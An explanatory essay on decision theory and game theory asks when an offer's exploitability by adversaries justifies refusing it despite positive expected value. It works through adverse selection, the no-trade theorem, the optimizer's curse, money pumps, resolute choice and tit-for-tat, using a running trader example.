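# When exploitability by adversaries is a reason to refuse a decision with positive expected value

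## Expected value, adversaries and exploitability

Expected value is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability, and the standard advice in decision theory is to choose the option with the highest expected value. In game theory, exploitability measures how badly a strategy can do against an opponent who has worked out how to beat it. A decision can look good on average and still be exploitable by an adversary, an agent who gains from the decision-maker's losses and chooses actions with their strategy in mind.

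A trader who deals with strangers faces a simple form of the conflict. The trader gains $10 from an ordinary counterparty and loses $5,000 to a hostile one. One counterparty in 1,000 is hostile, and the trader cannot tell which. The expected value of accepting an offer is 0.999 × $10 − 0.001 × $5,000 = $4.99. Refusing earns nothing, so the standard advice is to accept.

### What the sum measures

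The basic case for the advice is that it accounts for every possible outcome. According to *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a sound rule should consider all the outcomes an act might have, not just the best, worst or most likely, and weight each in proportion to its probability. The expected value therefore already includes the trader's $5,000 loss. Anyone who wants to refuse because of that loss has to explain why weighting it by its probability is not enough.

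A choice depends as much on how bad the worst outcome is, relative to the others, as on how the outcomes rank. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* shows this with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. If staying dry with the umbrella is worth 5, getting wet 0, and staying dry with free hands 10, then taking the umbrella has an expected value of 5 and leaving it has an expected value of 0.4 × 10 = 4. If the values are instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes rank in the same order, but leaving the umbrella has the higher expected value, 4.4 against 4.

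These values are utilities, numbers that express how strongly someone prefers one outcome to another. When the sum uses utilities instead of money, it is called expected utility. The distinction between money and utility goes back to Daniel Bernoulli, who argued in 1738 that an extra coin is worth less to a person the richer they already are. In his example, a lottery ticket gives an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing. Buying it for 9,000 ducats yields an average gain of 1,000 ducats, which can make the purchase sensible for a rich man but not for a pauper.

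The same is true of the trader's offer. If utility grows with the logarithm of wealth, as Bernoulli assumed, a trader who owns $10,000 should accept the offer and a trader who owns $6,000 should refuse it, because a hostile counterparty would take five-sixths of the second trader's wealth. This reason to refuse a bet with positive expected value has nothing to do with adversaries, since a one-in-1,000 chance of losing $5,000 to a flood would justify the same caution.

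### Chance and adversaries

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* uses a river crossing to compare chance with an opponent. A traveller must choose one of three bridges. The first is safe, the second has a 10% risk of death from falling rocks, and the third has a 20% risk of death from cobras. The traveller's plans don't affect these risks, so the traveller can watch the rocks and snakes for a while, work out the odds, and either take the safe bridge or accept the 10% risk to avoid a day's hike to reach it.

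The problem changes if the traveller is a fugitive and a pursuer with a gun is waiting on the far bank. She will shoot him if she waits at the bridge he picks. If he avoids the safe bridge because she will expect him there, she can follow the same reasoning and wait at the rocks. Any argument for him to pick a particular bridge is also an argument for her to wait there. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, a rational agent facing chance should ask what to do given what is likely to happen, while one facing other agents should ask what to do in response to people who have beliefs about what the agent will do.

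A probability estimate can therefore become wrong because someone relies on it. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, imagine experts who rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who knows the ranking avoids the top two, because the defenders may have prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they look too hard. He carries out the third, so the two attacks that the experts ranked as most likely now have a probability of zero.

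Secrecy does not solve the problem, as Brown and Cox show with a second example. Attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B a 60% chance, and a successful attack on an undefended target kills a million people. The defender can guard one target heavily, which cuts the deaths there to 100,000, or guard both lightly, which cuts the deaths at either to 200,000. An attacker who goes by the stated odds will choose B, so the defender should guard B alone. But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work. There is a 40% chance he learns that it would fail, in which case he attacks A. Guarding B alone then saves an expected 540,000 lives, while guarding both saves 576,000. A defender who guards only B has the right odds of success but is wrong about what the attacker will know when he chooses. Brown and Cox add that if the attacker's research could barely shift those odds,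 guarding B alone would still be correct, so the presence of an adversary does not always change the answer.

In *Nature plays with dice*, Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) reach a more general result of the same kind. They work out how best to divide a limited budget among several sites, assuming that each site's benefit rises linearly with the money spent there. When the threat is chance, the best plan is to concentrate the money where it does the most good, but when the threat is an opponent, it is to spread the money to reduce the damage possible at the most vulnerable site.

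Computer security has its own names for the contrast between adversarial and random errors. Anderson and Needham, in *Programming Satan's Computer*, compare designing secure protocols to programming a machine whose answers are wrong "at the most inconvenient possible moment". Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, contrasts this with "Murphy's computer", which suffers only random errors.

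### Policies and their worst opponents

An adversary responds to how someone makes decisions, so game theorists evaluate policies rather than single decisions. A policy is a rule for what to do in every situation of a given kind, such as "accept every offer", "refuse every offer" or "flip a coin to decide whether to accept".

A player who has a definite belief about the opponent can look for a best response, the action with the highest expected value given that belief. Without such a belief, the player can fall back on maximin, which chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. *Principles of Choice in Games Against Nature*, a set of notes on the University of Maryland, Baltimore County website, calls a strategy's worst payoff its security level, so maximin picks the strategy with the highest security level.

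For the fugitive, every fixed choice of bridge has a security level of zero, since the pursuer may be waiting there. He does better by choosing at random. If he takes the safe bridge with probability 36/121, the rocks with 40/121 and the cobras with 45/121, he survives with probability 72/121, about 59.5%, wherever she waits. No other policy guarantees him more. He uses the most dangerous bridge most often so that the pursuer's chance of success is the same at every bridge. The guarantee is an average, however, and he still dies about four times in ten.

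John von Neumann's minimax theorem shows that such a figure exists in every finite two-player zero-sum game, a game in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The most that one player can guarantee equals the least to which the other can hold that player, and game theorists call this amount the value of the game. It supplies the yardstick for exploitability. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, and *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) both use the same definition:

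exploitability of a policy = value of the game − the policy's expected payoff against its worst opponent

A fugitive who always takes the safe bridge has a worst-case payoff of 0, so his policy has an exploitability of 0.595, compared with 0 for the random policy.

A player whose policy has positive exploitability may still lose nothing. Rock-paper-scissors has a value of 0 if a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1. *Nonparametric Strategy Test* (2023) notes that its only equilibrium (a pair of policies where neither player gains by switching alone) has both players choose each throw a third of the time. Suppose a player throws rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each. An opponent who always throws paper wins a quarter of a point per round, so the policy's exploitability is 1/4. Against someone who always throws scissors, the same policy earns a quarter of a point per round, while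 the even mix would earn nothing. The best response to that opponent, always throwing rock, earns one point per round but has an exploitability of 1. *StratFormer* (2026), which studies the problem in simplified poker, describes equilibrium play as safe but says it may miss gains when the opponent plays badly.

Judging a policy by its results against familiar opponents carries the opposite danger. According to *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026), tests against fixed opponents can reward players who have merely found those opponents' particular flaws and remain open to a counterattack. The paper therefore also scores its game-playing programs against an exact worst-case adversary, averaging the shortfall over the players.

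For the trader, accepting is the best response to the belief that one counterparty in 1,000 is hostile. Refusing is the maximin choice because it guarantees $0, whereas accepting could lose $5,000. If an adversary could choose the type of counterparty, the value of the game would be $0 and the policy of accepting every offer would have an exploitability of $5,000 per offer. That figure would be the same if only one counterparty in a billion were hostile, because exploitability is measured against the worst opponent, however rare. The expected-value calculation assumes that the share of hostile counterparties would not change in response to the trader's policy.

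Maximin seems excessive when there is no opponent. Decision theorists call such cases "games against nature", as in Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (1951). According to another page of notes from UMBC, maximin is too pessimistic for these games because nature is not malevolent. The trader's case falls between the fugitive's and the traveller's, since nearly all counterparties mean no harm but a few do.

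### Exploitation through a series of trades

Philosophers often use "exploitable" in a different sense, to describe an agent whom someone can lead through a series of choices to a guaranteed loss. Riley Harris's summary of Adam Bales's paper *Will AI avoid exploitation?* gives the example of someone who will pay $1 to swap an apple for an orange and another $1 to swap back. After both trades, this person has the original apple and $2 less. Such a series is called a money pump. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) presents money pumps as a way to show that certain patterns of preference are irrational.

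Someone can be safe from money pumps and still be exploitable in the game-theoretic sense. Harris points out that a person whose preferences can't be money-pumped may still lose money to someone who knows the stock market better. The trader is in that position. Wanting $10 and not wanting to lose $5,000 are consistent preferences, and no sequence of swaps turns them into a sure loss, but the trader doesn't know who is on the other side. From here on, "exploitability" on its own means the shortfall against the worst opponent.

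### How large the loss can be

A trader with ample funds can absorb a $5,000 loss and keep trading, even though a gain is only $10. Each offer has an expected value of $4.99, so about 1,000 further offers will recover the loss on average. If $5,000 is all the trader has, a single offer still has an expected value of $4.99, but the loss ends the business, and the trader can't take the later offers that would have recovered it.

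One encounter can't cost more than $5,000 in either case. Exploitation is unbounded when the loss has no finite limit, whether in one encounter or over many. For example, a trader who promises to deliver goods next year at a fixed price, without owning them, loses more as the market price rises, and that price has no upper limit. A limit on each encounter may not limit the total either. If a trader's policy is to accept every offer, with no rule for stopping, hostile counterparties can keep taking $5,000 for as long as the trader can find or borrow the money.

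The expected loss can be finite even when the possible loss has no cap. Suppose that a contract can cost $2, $4, $8 and so on without end. If the probabilities of these losses are 3/4, 3/16, 3/64 and so on, each a quarter of the one before, the expected loss is $3. If they are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, each term adds $1 and the expected loss is infinite. Whether the expected loss is finite therefore depends on how fast the probabilities shrink at sizes of loss that nobody has yet observed, and an adversary may have some influence over those probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rivals to expected utility, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), counts infinite or unbounded value among four major challenges to expected utility theory.

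### The break-even share

The trader's case depends on an estimate of the share of counterparties who are hostile. For a gain g and a loss L, the expected value falls to zero at a break-even share of g/(g + L), which here is 10/5,010, about 0.2%, or one counterparty in 501. The trader's estimate of one in 1,000 is below that, but not by much. If two in 1,000 are hostile, the expected value is 0.998 × 10 − 0.002 × 5,000, a loss of two cents per offer.

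An error by a factor of two would therefore erase the gain, and hostile counterparties have good reason to seek out a trader who accepts everything. But if a small chance of meeting an adversary always justified refusal, the trader could never deal with a stranger, and would give up $10 on 999 offers in every 1,000. When should the trader refuse an offer with positive expected value? In those cases, is exploitability a separate reason to refuse, or a loss that the calculation left out?

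## Correcting the estimate when someone else chose the offer

The trader's figure of one hostile counterparty in 1,000 describes everyone in the market. The expected value of an offer depends on the proportion of hostile people among those who approach this trader, which may be higher. Economists call this problem adverse selection. People tend to make or accept offers that are good for them, and the same terms can be bad for the other side.

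Suppose hostile counterparties are five times as likely as ordinary ones to make the trader an offer. For every 999 offers from ordinary people, there are five from hostile ones, so about 0.5% of offers are hostile. The expected value of accepting is 0.995 × $10 − 0.005 × $5,000, or about −$15, so the ordinary expected-value rule is enough to justify refusing. The earlier figure of $4.99 was based on the probability that a random person is hostile, but the trader needed the probability that a person who makes this offer is hostile.

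The correction is easiest to make in odds. The odds that a random counterparty is hostile are 1 to 999. A hostile party is five times as likely as an ordinary one to make the offer, so the odds become 5 to 999. The break-even share of one in 501 corresponds to odds of 1 to 500, so the offer stops being worth accepting once hostile parties are about twice as likely as ordinary ones to make it. The correction can also raise the expected value. If newcomers need an introduction from an old customer, and hostile people are half as likely as ordinary people to get one, an offer is worth about $7.49.

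The trader needs to adjust the one-in-1,000 figure if it is the share of hostile people in the whole market. If it is instead the share of past offers to this trader that came from hostile people, it already reflects who chose to make an offer, and multiplying it by five would count that effect twice. Even then, past offers are a guide to future ones only while the same kinds of people keep making them.

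### Buying a company from someone who knows its value

The correction can reverse a decision even when the buyer's estimates are exactly right. In a problem that William Samuelson and Max Bazerman published in 1985, a buyer can make one bid for a company whose value to its owner is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Only the owner knows this value. The company would be worth 1.5 times as much under the buyer's management. The owner accepts any bid that is at least what the company is worth to him.

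A buyer who bids 60 loses 15 on average if the owner accepts. The owner accepts only if the company is worth 60 or less to him, and those companies are worth 30 on average to their owners and so 45 to the buyer. A buyer who ignored the owner's choice would expect to gain 15, because the average company is worth 50 to its owner and so 75 to the buyer.

Every other positive bid fails in the same way. If the buyer bids b, the companies on sale at that price are worth an average of b/2 to their owners and 0.75b to the buyer, who therefore loses a quarter of the bid on average, so the best bid is zero. The owner's private knowledge prevents a sale even though the company is always worth more to the buyer than to the owner, and at any given value some price would leave both better off.

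Either of two changes to the problem would make bidding profitable. If the company were worth more than twice as much to the buyer as to the owner, the gain from better management would outweigh the loss from selection. Alternatively, if an audit ruled out any value below 50, a bid of 60 would buy companies worth 55 on average to their owners and 82.5 to the buyer, for an average gain of 22.5. The owner would still sell only the worse companies, but even the worst of them would be worth 75 to the buyer, which is more than the bid.

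### Lemons and the no-trade theorem

In 1970, George Akerlof described the same process for a whole market, using second-hand cars as his example. Sellers know whether their car is a "lemon", a bad one, but buyers cannot tell. Buyers therefore offer a price that suits the average car, so owners of the best cars keep them. The average car on sale is now worse, so buyers offer less, and more owners withdraw.

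With the company's numbers, a car market could shrink to nothing. Suppose buyers start by offering 75, which is what the average car is worth to them. Only owners whose cars are worth 75 or less to them will sell, and those cars are worth 56.25 on average to a buyer. If buyers drop their offer to 56.25, the cars still on sale are worth about 42 on average to them. Each round lowers the offer by another quarter. Insurers face this problem as sellers. Ali, Mihm and colleagues note in *Adverse and Advantageous Selection in the Laboratory* (2021) that people who privately know they are likely to make a claim have more reason to buy a policy, and that an insurer should take this into account when setting premiums.

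Cars and companies can at least be worth more to one person than to another. In a pure bet, whatever one side wins the other loses, and the case against trading is stronger. Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved a general result in 1982, now known as the no-trade theorem: under certain conditions, private information alone never gives people a reason to trade. The conditions are demanding:

- Before anyone receives private information, the traders assign the same probabilities to events, and they agree on what each piece of information would mean.
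- They have already made every exchange that suits their different needs and attitudes to risk.
- None of them enjoys risk for its own sake.
- It is common knowledge that everyone is willing to trade, which means that each trader knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on.

Two people who care only about average winnings will each accept a bet against the other only if its expected value is non-negative given that the other accepts too. Their winnings always add up to zero, so their expected winnings, calculated from the same starting probabilities, must also add up to zero. Since neither person's expected winnings are negative, both must be zero. If the bettors dislike risk even slightly, they will not bet.

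The trader's business does not meet the second condition, because an ordinary counterparty values the goods more than the trader does and both can gain from a sale. The theorem is a reason to suspect an offer when the other side could gain only what the trader would lose.

### Betting against hidden information

People who start from different beliefs can still find bets that both want to take, but their beliefs have to differ by more than one might expect. Morris (1997), in *Risk, Uncertainty and Hidden Information*, describes two people considering a bet on whether a Republican will win an election. Each receives a private signal between 0 and 1, and high signals are more likely if the Republican is going to win. They decide simultaneously, and the bet goes ahead only if both accept.

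Suppose one bettor starts out 75% confident of a Republican win, the other starts at 25%, and the bet is at even money. If the first bettor looked only at his own signal, he would bet on the Republican whenever it was above 0.25. But his opponent will bet against the Republican only when her own signal is low enough, so her acceptance is evidence against a Republican win. Once both allow for this, he bets only on signals above 0.5 and she bets only on signals below 0.5. A signal of 0.5 is uninformative, so by itself it would leave him at odds of 3 to 1 in favour of the Republican, but her willingness to bet brings those odds down to evens.

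In this example, no bet can take place at any price unless one person's starting odds are more than four times the other's. If one person puts the chance of a Republican win at 60% and the other puts it at 40%, their odds are 1.5 and 0.67. The ratio is only 2.25, so they can't bet with each other, even though each knows that the other disagrees.

A better price can even be a reason to refuse. In another of Morris's examples, a contract pays $1 if an event happens. The buyer starts with a probability of 5/6 and the seller with 1/2, and each privately gets a good or bad signal that is right two times in three. A buyer with a bad signal values the contract at about 71 cents. At 70 cents he buys, because the seller would sell at that price whatever her signal was, so he learns nothing from her offer. At 60 cents she would sell only if her signal was bad too. Her offer therefore lowers his valuation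 to about 56 cents, and he should refuse. At 55 cents he should buy again. This reversal depends on having only a few possible signals. If signals vary smoothly enough, better prices always make a bettor more willing to bet.

Morris uses these results to explain why people often refuse to bet either way on an event whose probability they don't know, even though standard theory implies that they should take one side or the other at almost any odds. Someone else may know more about the probability, and that person might be the one proposing the bet. Frank Ramsey raised the same concern in the 1920s, when he proposed measuring beliefs by the bets people would accept. He warned that offering someone a bet may change their belief.

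Hidden information cannot fully explain why people avoid bets with unknown odds. In Daniel Ellsberg's thought experiment, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls and another holds 100 balls in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, even when they can pick the colour themselves, which prevents anyone from using knowledge of the mix against them. Morris suggests that they are misapplying a sensible habit of assuming that people who ask for odds either way "are probably about to exploit you". The economist Truman Bewley doubted that suspicion explains much, because people usually seem very fond of their own decisions. The habit can also lead a bettor to defer too much to the other side's odds.

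### The optimizer's curse

Selection can distort an estimate even when nobody is hostile, because the decision-maker selects too. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) consider someone who estimates the value of several options and takes the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is right on average, the highest one is likely to be highest partly because it is too high, so the chosen option will tend to be worth less than estimated.

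Their simplest case has three options, all worth zero. The estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of them fall within 1 of the true value. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, even though the option it describes is worth nothing. The overestimate grows with the number of options, and with 30 it averages about 2, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

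The curse weakens as the options' true values move further apart, but more slowly than the original paper reported. In their *Correction to* the paper (2007), Smith and Winkler fixed an error in their simulation. When the true values of the three options are 1 apart, the chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.54 on average, rather than the 0.22 first reported. When they are 2 apart, the shortfall is 0.21 rather than 0.05, even though the decision-maker picks the best option 92% of the time. Someone can therefore pick the best option and still overestimate its value, which matters when deciding whether to accept the best offer or refuse them all.

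Bidders at an auction face a version of this problem called the winner's curse. Suppose an oil field is worth $100 million to any company that buys it, and three companies make unbiased estimates of its value with a standard deviation of $10 million. The highest estimate will average about $108.5 million, so if each company bids its own estimate, the winner will overpay by about $8.5 million on average. With 30 bidders, the average overpayment rises to about $20 million. A bidder should therefore estimate the field's value on the assumption that every rival's estimate was lower.

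An adversary can exploit the curse while hiding the signs of it. A seller with 30 worthless paintings might find out how a buyer has privately valued each one, then offer only the one the buyer values most. The buyer doesn't know that the seller could have offered the other 29, and so has no obvious reason to suspect that this one was selected.

### Shrinking an estimate towards a prior

Smith and Winkler recommend correcting each estimate with a prior, a view of how good such options usually are that the decision-maker holds before looking at this one. The correction pulls the estimate towards the prior and is stronger when the estimate is noisier. If the true values of options and the errors in the estimates both follow the normal, bell-shaped distribution, the formula is:

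corrected value = prior average + w × (estimate − prior average), where w = s²/(s² + e²)

Here s is the standard deviation of the true values and e is the standard deviation of the errors. The three worthless options all have a true value of zero, so s and w are both zero, and every estimate is corrected to zero. If s and e are equal, w is one half, and an estimate of 2 with a prior average of 0 becomes 1.

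The correction can change which option looks best. Suppose true values have a prior mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An estimate of 3 whose error has a standard deviation of 2 shrinks to 0.6. An estimate of 1.5 whose error has a standard deviation of 0.5 shrinks only to 1.2, which makes the second option the better choice.

In 2011, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, applied this reasoning to donations. He argued that donors should combine even unbiased estimates of a charity's cost-effectiveness with a prior about how much good a charity is likely to do, rather than take the estimates literally. A back-of-the-envelope calculation that puts one charity far above the rest should then change a donor's mind less than a careful study with a more modest result. The same reasoning applies to estimates of vast payoffs at tiny probabilities, since a small error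 in such a probability can be larger than the probability itself.

If the prior differs from the real distribution of values, some of the bias will remain, as *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) points out. Estimating the prior from the options themselves, using a hierarchical model, can make the choice of prior less arbitrary. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler took this approach and that an article by the post's author did so a year later. The method needs a reasonable number of comparable options, which a person weighing one unusual offer may not have.

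Shrinkage also can't account for information that only the other party has, and this limit matters more when there is an adversary. Shrinkage is enough to protect the buyer of the painting because the seller chose it by looking at the buyer's valuations. Once the buyer has shrunk the valuation correctly, the seller's choice adds no further information. But the owner of the company knows its true value, so his acceptance reveals something that is missing from the buyer's estimate, however carefully the buyer has shrunk it, and the buyer also has to consider what acceptance implies about the value.

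### Who corrects for selection

In experiments, many people make this kind of correction and many don't. Ali and colleagues had pairs of students vote between a safe payment and a risky one. The safe option paid each of them $12 in some rounds and $16 in others. The risky option paid each of them $10 or $20 with equal chances, and took effect only if both voted for it. One student in each pair knew how the risky option would turn out. In some rounds the risky option paid one student $20 and the other $10, and in other rounds it paid both the same amount.

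An uninformed student whose payoff is opposed to the partner's should always vote for the safe option, because a self-interested partner will vote for the risky one only when it pays the partner $20 and the student $10. When their payoffs match, a case called advantageous selection, the student should always vote for the risky option, because the partner will block it if it would pay badly.

With opposed payoffs and a safe payment of $12, the share of students voting for the risky option fell from 78% when neither student knew the outcome to 48% when the partner knew it. But only 21% of the 86 students voted correctly in all four kinds of round. Ali and colleagues then ran the experiment with new groups playing against a computer that followed a known, self-interested rule. The table gives the share of students who made the right choice in every round of each type.

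| Version of the experiment | Students | Payoffs opposed | Payoffs matched | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human partner | 86 | 52% | 30% | 21% |
| Computer partner | 82 | 74% | 43% | 40% |
| Same students, after questions about the computer's vote | 82 | 77% | 61% | 57% |
| Computer partner, after seeing own payoffs | 86 | 78% | 63% | 56% |
| Computer partner, after also seeing what the other choice would have paid | 83 | 82% | 76% | 71% |

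Some of the mistakes against human partners cost little. Because the informed students didn't always vote in their own interest, an uninformed student who chose the risky option with opposed payoffs earned an average of $11.60 instead of $12. Doubt about the partner's behaviour also explains part of the gap between the first two rows, but it cannot explain the errors against the computer, whose rule the students knew. In the third version, 89% of students correctly answered every question about what the computer's vote implied, and this group included three-quarters of those who still chose wrongly afterwards. Most of the students who chose wrongly could therefore follow each step when asked about it, but failed to put the steps together when they had to choose.

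In every version, the students were better at avoiding a bad selection than at taking advantage of a good one. Ali and colleagues suggest that ordinary experience teaches only the first skill, because people who wrongly trust someone find out when they lose money, while people who wrongly refuse never learn what they missed. In line with this, showing students what the other choice would have paid raised the share of right answers from 63% to 76% when payoffs matched, and made little difference when they were opposed. The evidence for that increase is fairly weak, since a difference that large would arise by chance about 6.5% of the time.

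Selection is harder to handle when it builds up over time. Earlier experiments had suggested that people cope better when events unfold in sequence, as in auctions where the price rises in steps. Araujo, Wang and Wilson tested this with 336 students in *The Times They Are a-Changing*. In the main version, three players each held one of four balls with hidden values from 1 to 100, and the fourth ball was unclaimed. Each player learned the value of their own ball at a random time over three rounds, and could then keep it or swap it for the unclaimed one. Players who swapped gave up low-valued balls, so the unclaimed ball was likely to get worse each round.

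The first player to move should therefore become less choosy as the game goes on, keeping any ball worth at least 51 in the first round, 35 in the second and 28 in the third. In the later games, players' average thresholds were about 47, 43 and 39. About a third of players lowered their thresholds from round to round and came close to the best strategy. Most of the others used much the same threshold throughout.

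The second kind of player did not learn to adjust with practice. After many bad swaps they grew more pessimistic about swapping in general, even in the opening round, when nobody had yet had a chance to give up a bad ball. The share who adjusted was still only a third in a version with no other players, where the experimenters removed the best unclaimed balls as the rounds went by, so failing to think about other people's motives is not the only source of the error. Araujo and colleagues think that professionals in finance or insurance may do better, because people who understand selection are more likely to enter those jobs, but their subjects were all undergraduates.

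### When the correction is small

Some people who write about trading use "adverse selection" much more broadly, for almost any case where an option is open because others passed it up or took the other side. An empty carriage on a crowded train may have broken air conditioning. The only leftovers at the end of a holiday weekend are the dishes nobody liked. Someone who agrees to buy a field at whatever price the owner names will pay far too much. On this view, the chance to make a trade is always evidence that the trade is worse than it looks, though it may still be worth making.

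Critics object that these examples mix different failures. In economics, adverse selection requires one side to know something that the other doesn't. The leftovers involve no hidden information, since everyone can see the food and the best of it went first. The buyer of the field might know its value, and went wrong by not setting a maximum price. The remedies also differ: arriving earlier, setting a limit, or working out what the other side knows. In every case, though, someone treated an option as a random draw when it wasn't one, and that mistake always calls for a correction to the expected value. Only the hidden-information cases involve another person whose choice depends on facts that the decision-maker lacks.

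Critics also point out that most everyday purchases turn out well. A shopper buying a carton of milk rarely needs to wonder what the shop knows, because the shop profits on every carton, charges everyone the same price, and would make the same offer whether or not this shopper was going to be happy with the milk. Its willingness to sell is therefore hardly evidence of anything. The trader can likewise look for counterparties with a visible, ordinary reason to trade. Among them, hostile parties may no longer be five times as likely as ordinary ones to make the offer. As that multiple falls towards one, the expected value rises back towards $4.99.

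The reason must be hard for a hostile party to fake. If a stranger tells the trader that he needs the goods by Friday, anyone could have invented that explanation, and hostile strangers may be the most likely to have one ready. A long record of honest dealing with other traders is better evidence, because someone who planned to cheat would have had to spend years building it.

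## Judging the rule one follows rather than the single decision

Even a correct estimate of an offer's value can go out of date once hostile people learn how the trader decides. With one hostile counterparty in 1,000, accepting an offer is worth $4.99 on average. If people learn that this trader accepts everything, and the hostile share rises to three in 1,000, the average value falls to 0.997 × $10 − 0.003 × $5,000 = −$5.03.

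The hostile share rose because of the trader's policy of accepting every offer, not because of any single acceptance. If the trader had accepted just one offer in private, the share would have stayed the same. The trader should therefore compare policies, calculating the expected value of each using the hostile share it would produce.

Instead of refusing every offer, the trader can accept some at random. Suppose a cheat has to spend $2,000 on false papers before he can try to take the $5,000. If the trader accepts a random 39% of offers, a cheat can expect to take only $1,950, and one who cares only about money will stay away. With no cheats left, each offer is worth $3.90. Even if one offer in 1,000 still comes from a cheat, each is worth about $1.95, which is less than the $4.99 from accepting every offer at that rate of cheating but better than a loss.

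### A finite money pump

Some policies lose money even when the other side has no hidden information. Gustafsson opens with a job candidate in 1955 who has an offer of a full professorship at $5,000. The candidate would rather have an assistant professorship at $6,000 because it pays much more. An associate professorship at $5,500 seems better still, because it carries more prestige for slightly less money. For the same reason, the full professorship seems better than the associate one. The dean charges $20 for each swap, so after three swaps the candidate has the original offer and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the cycle.

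A candidate with foresight can avoid this loss by reasoning backwards from the last offer. Anyone who accepts the second swap will also accept the third, and so end up with the full professorship and $60 less. The candidate would rather refuse the second swap and keep the assistant professorship, having paid only $20. The candidate therefore accepts only the first swap, which gives them a job that seemed better than the original one.

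Gustafsson's answer is to change the order of the offers. The dean now announces all three in advance, and the candidate can accept only one:

1. Pay $20 and keep the full professorship.
2. If the candidate refuses, swap it for the associate professorship.
3. If the candidate refuses again, swap it for the assistant professorship.

A candidate who refuses all three offers keeps the full professorship without paying anything. But at the third offer, the candidate would take the assistant professorship. The second offer is therefore a choice between the associate and assistant professorships, and the candidate would take the associate one. The first offer is then a choice between the associate professorship and the full professorship minus $20, and the candidate pays the $20.

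In this version, the candidate's foresight causes the loss. The dean needs no information that the candidate lacks, which matters because losing to someone better informed is not a sign of irrationality. The candidate also doesn't have to predict how someone who has already chosen irrationally would behave later, because the sequence ends at the first offer. Gustafsson adds that if small extra payments don't break the cycle of preferences, a longer sequence of offers can extract more than $1 million.

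### Sticking to a plan

The candidate might avoid exploitation by deciding at the start to refuse all three offers, and then doing so. Philosophers call this resolute choice. Gustafsson distinguishes six versions of it and rejects them all as replies to the argument.

In the simplest version, the candidate follows the plan even when they would rather not, so at the third offer they turn down the assistant professorship despite preferring it to the full one. Gustafsson considers this irrational, because a person's preferences should already include everything they care about. The plan made sense as a way to avoid paying the dean $20, but by the third offer the candidate no longer risks paying it. A more cautious version, in which people keep to a plan unless they prefer to abandon it, doesn't help either, because the candidate does prefer to abandon it.

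The candidate may care about keeping to plans, or about not being a dupe. Some defenders of resolute choice treat this concern as a second-order preference, a preference about how to act on one's other preferences. Gustafsson replies that any such concern belongs with the candidate's ordinary preferences. He also thinks it is irrational to value a plan for its own sake once the reasons for making it have gone, just as it is to keep paying for something because of money already spent.

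Two other versions do stop the dean. The candidate could adopt new preferences along with the plan, and stop wanting the assistant professorship. Gustafsson thinks this supports his argument, because the candidate had to give up the cyclic preferences to avoid the loss. Or the candidate could become unable to depart from the plan, for instance by signing a contract that forbids any swap. But the original problem didn't include this option, and it may cost more than the dean's $20.

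These replies are stronger as a defence of a theory of rational preference than as advice. Gustafsson wants to show that cyclic preferences are irrational, but someone who only wants to keep their money can use either escape, as long as it is available and costs less than the loss.

### Avoiding sure loss without maximizing expected utility

Adam Bales argues that avoiding sure losses doesn't require maximizing expected utility. Expected utility theory rests on four axioms, and Gustafsson has money pumps for people who violate three of them: completeness (being able to compare any two options), transitivity, and independence (not reversing a preference because both options now carry the same chance of some third outcome). The fourth axiom, continuity, implies that a small enough risk of a terrible outcome is worth taking for some benefit. Gustafsson says his argument for continuity is only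 "almost" a money-pump argument.

Someone who violates continuity might pay a penny to remove a 1% risk of disaster, another penny to remove a 0.01% risk, and so on, however small the risk. Gustafsson finds this hard to defend, but it isn't a sure loss, because each penny buys a little more safety. He also describes a complete decision rule of this kind, called stochastic leximin, that nobody can exploit for a sure loss through a series of swaps. It ranks options by the chance of the worst outcome and looks at the next worst only to break ties. A trader who followed it would refuse every offer that carried any chance of losing $5,000, even one in a billion, and so would never do business with a stranger.

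Bales also doubts that immunity to money pumps is worth much effort. It protects people only against an exploiter who knows their preferences and can offer the right trades, and such an exploiter may find an easier method, such as fraud. Company boards that decide by majority vote can prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X even when every director's own preferences are consistent, yet companies keep using majority votes.

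### How much an opponent can gain from tit-for-tat

A trader who knows that a policy avoids sure losses still doesn't know how much it could lose to a clever opponent. Game theorists have worked out this maximum loss for some simple policies, including tit-for-tat, which repeats whatever the opponent did in the previous round.

Suppose two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. A tit-for-tat player who starts by cooperating loses the first round 5 to 0 to someone who always defects. After that, both defect and get 1 point each per round. After 1,000 rounds the score is 1,004 to 999.

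The opponent can win another round 5–0 only after she cooperates while the tit-for-tat player is still repeating her last defection, and she loses that round 0–5. Her lead can therefore never exceed 5 points. If she defected in every round, a player who always cooperated would be 5,000 points behind after 1,000 rounds. The best response would be to defect from the start, which would earn 1,000 points, only one more than tit-for-tat.

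The limit of 5 points applies to each opponent separately. Against 1,000 strangers who each defect once and leave, a tit-for-tat player falls 5,000 points behind. An opponent who can return under a new name gains the same 5-point lead each time. The total loss stays small only if the player can recognise old opponents and does not meet too many new ones.

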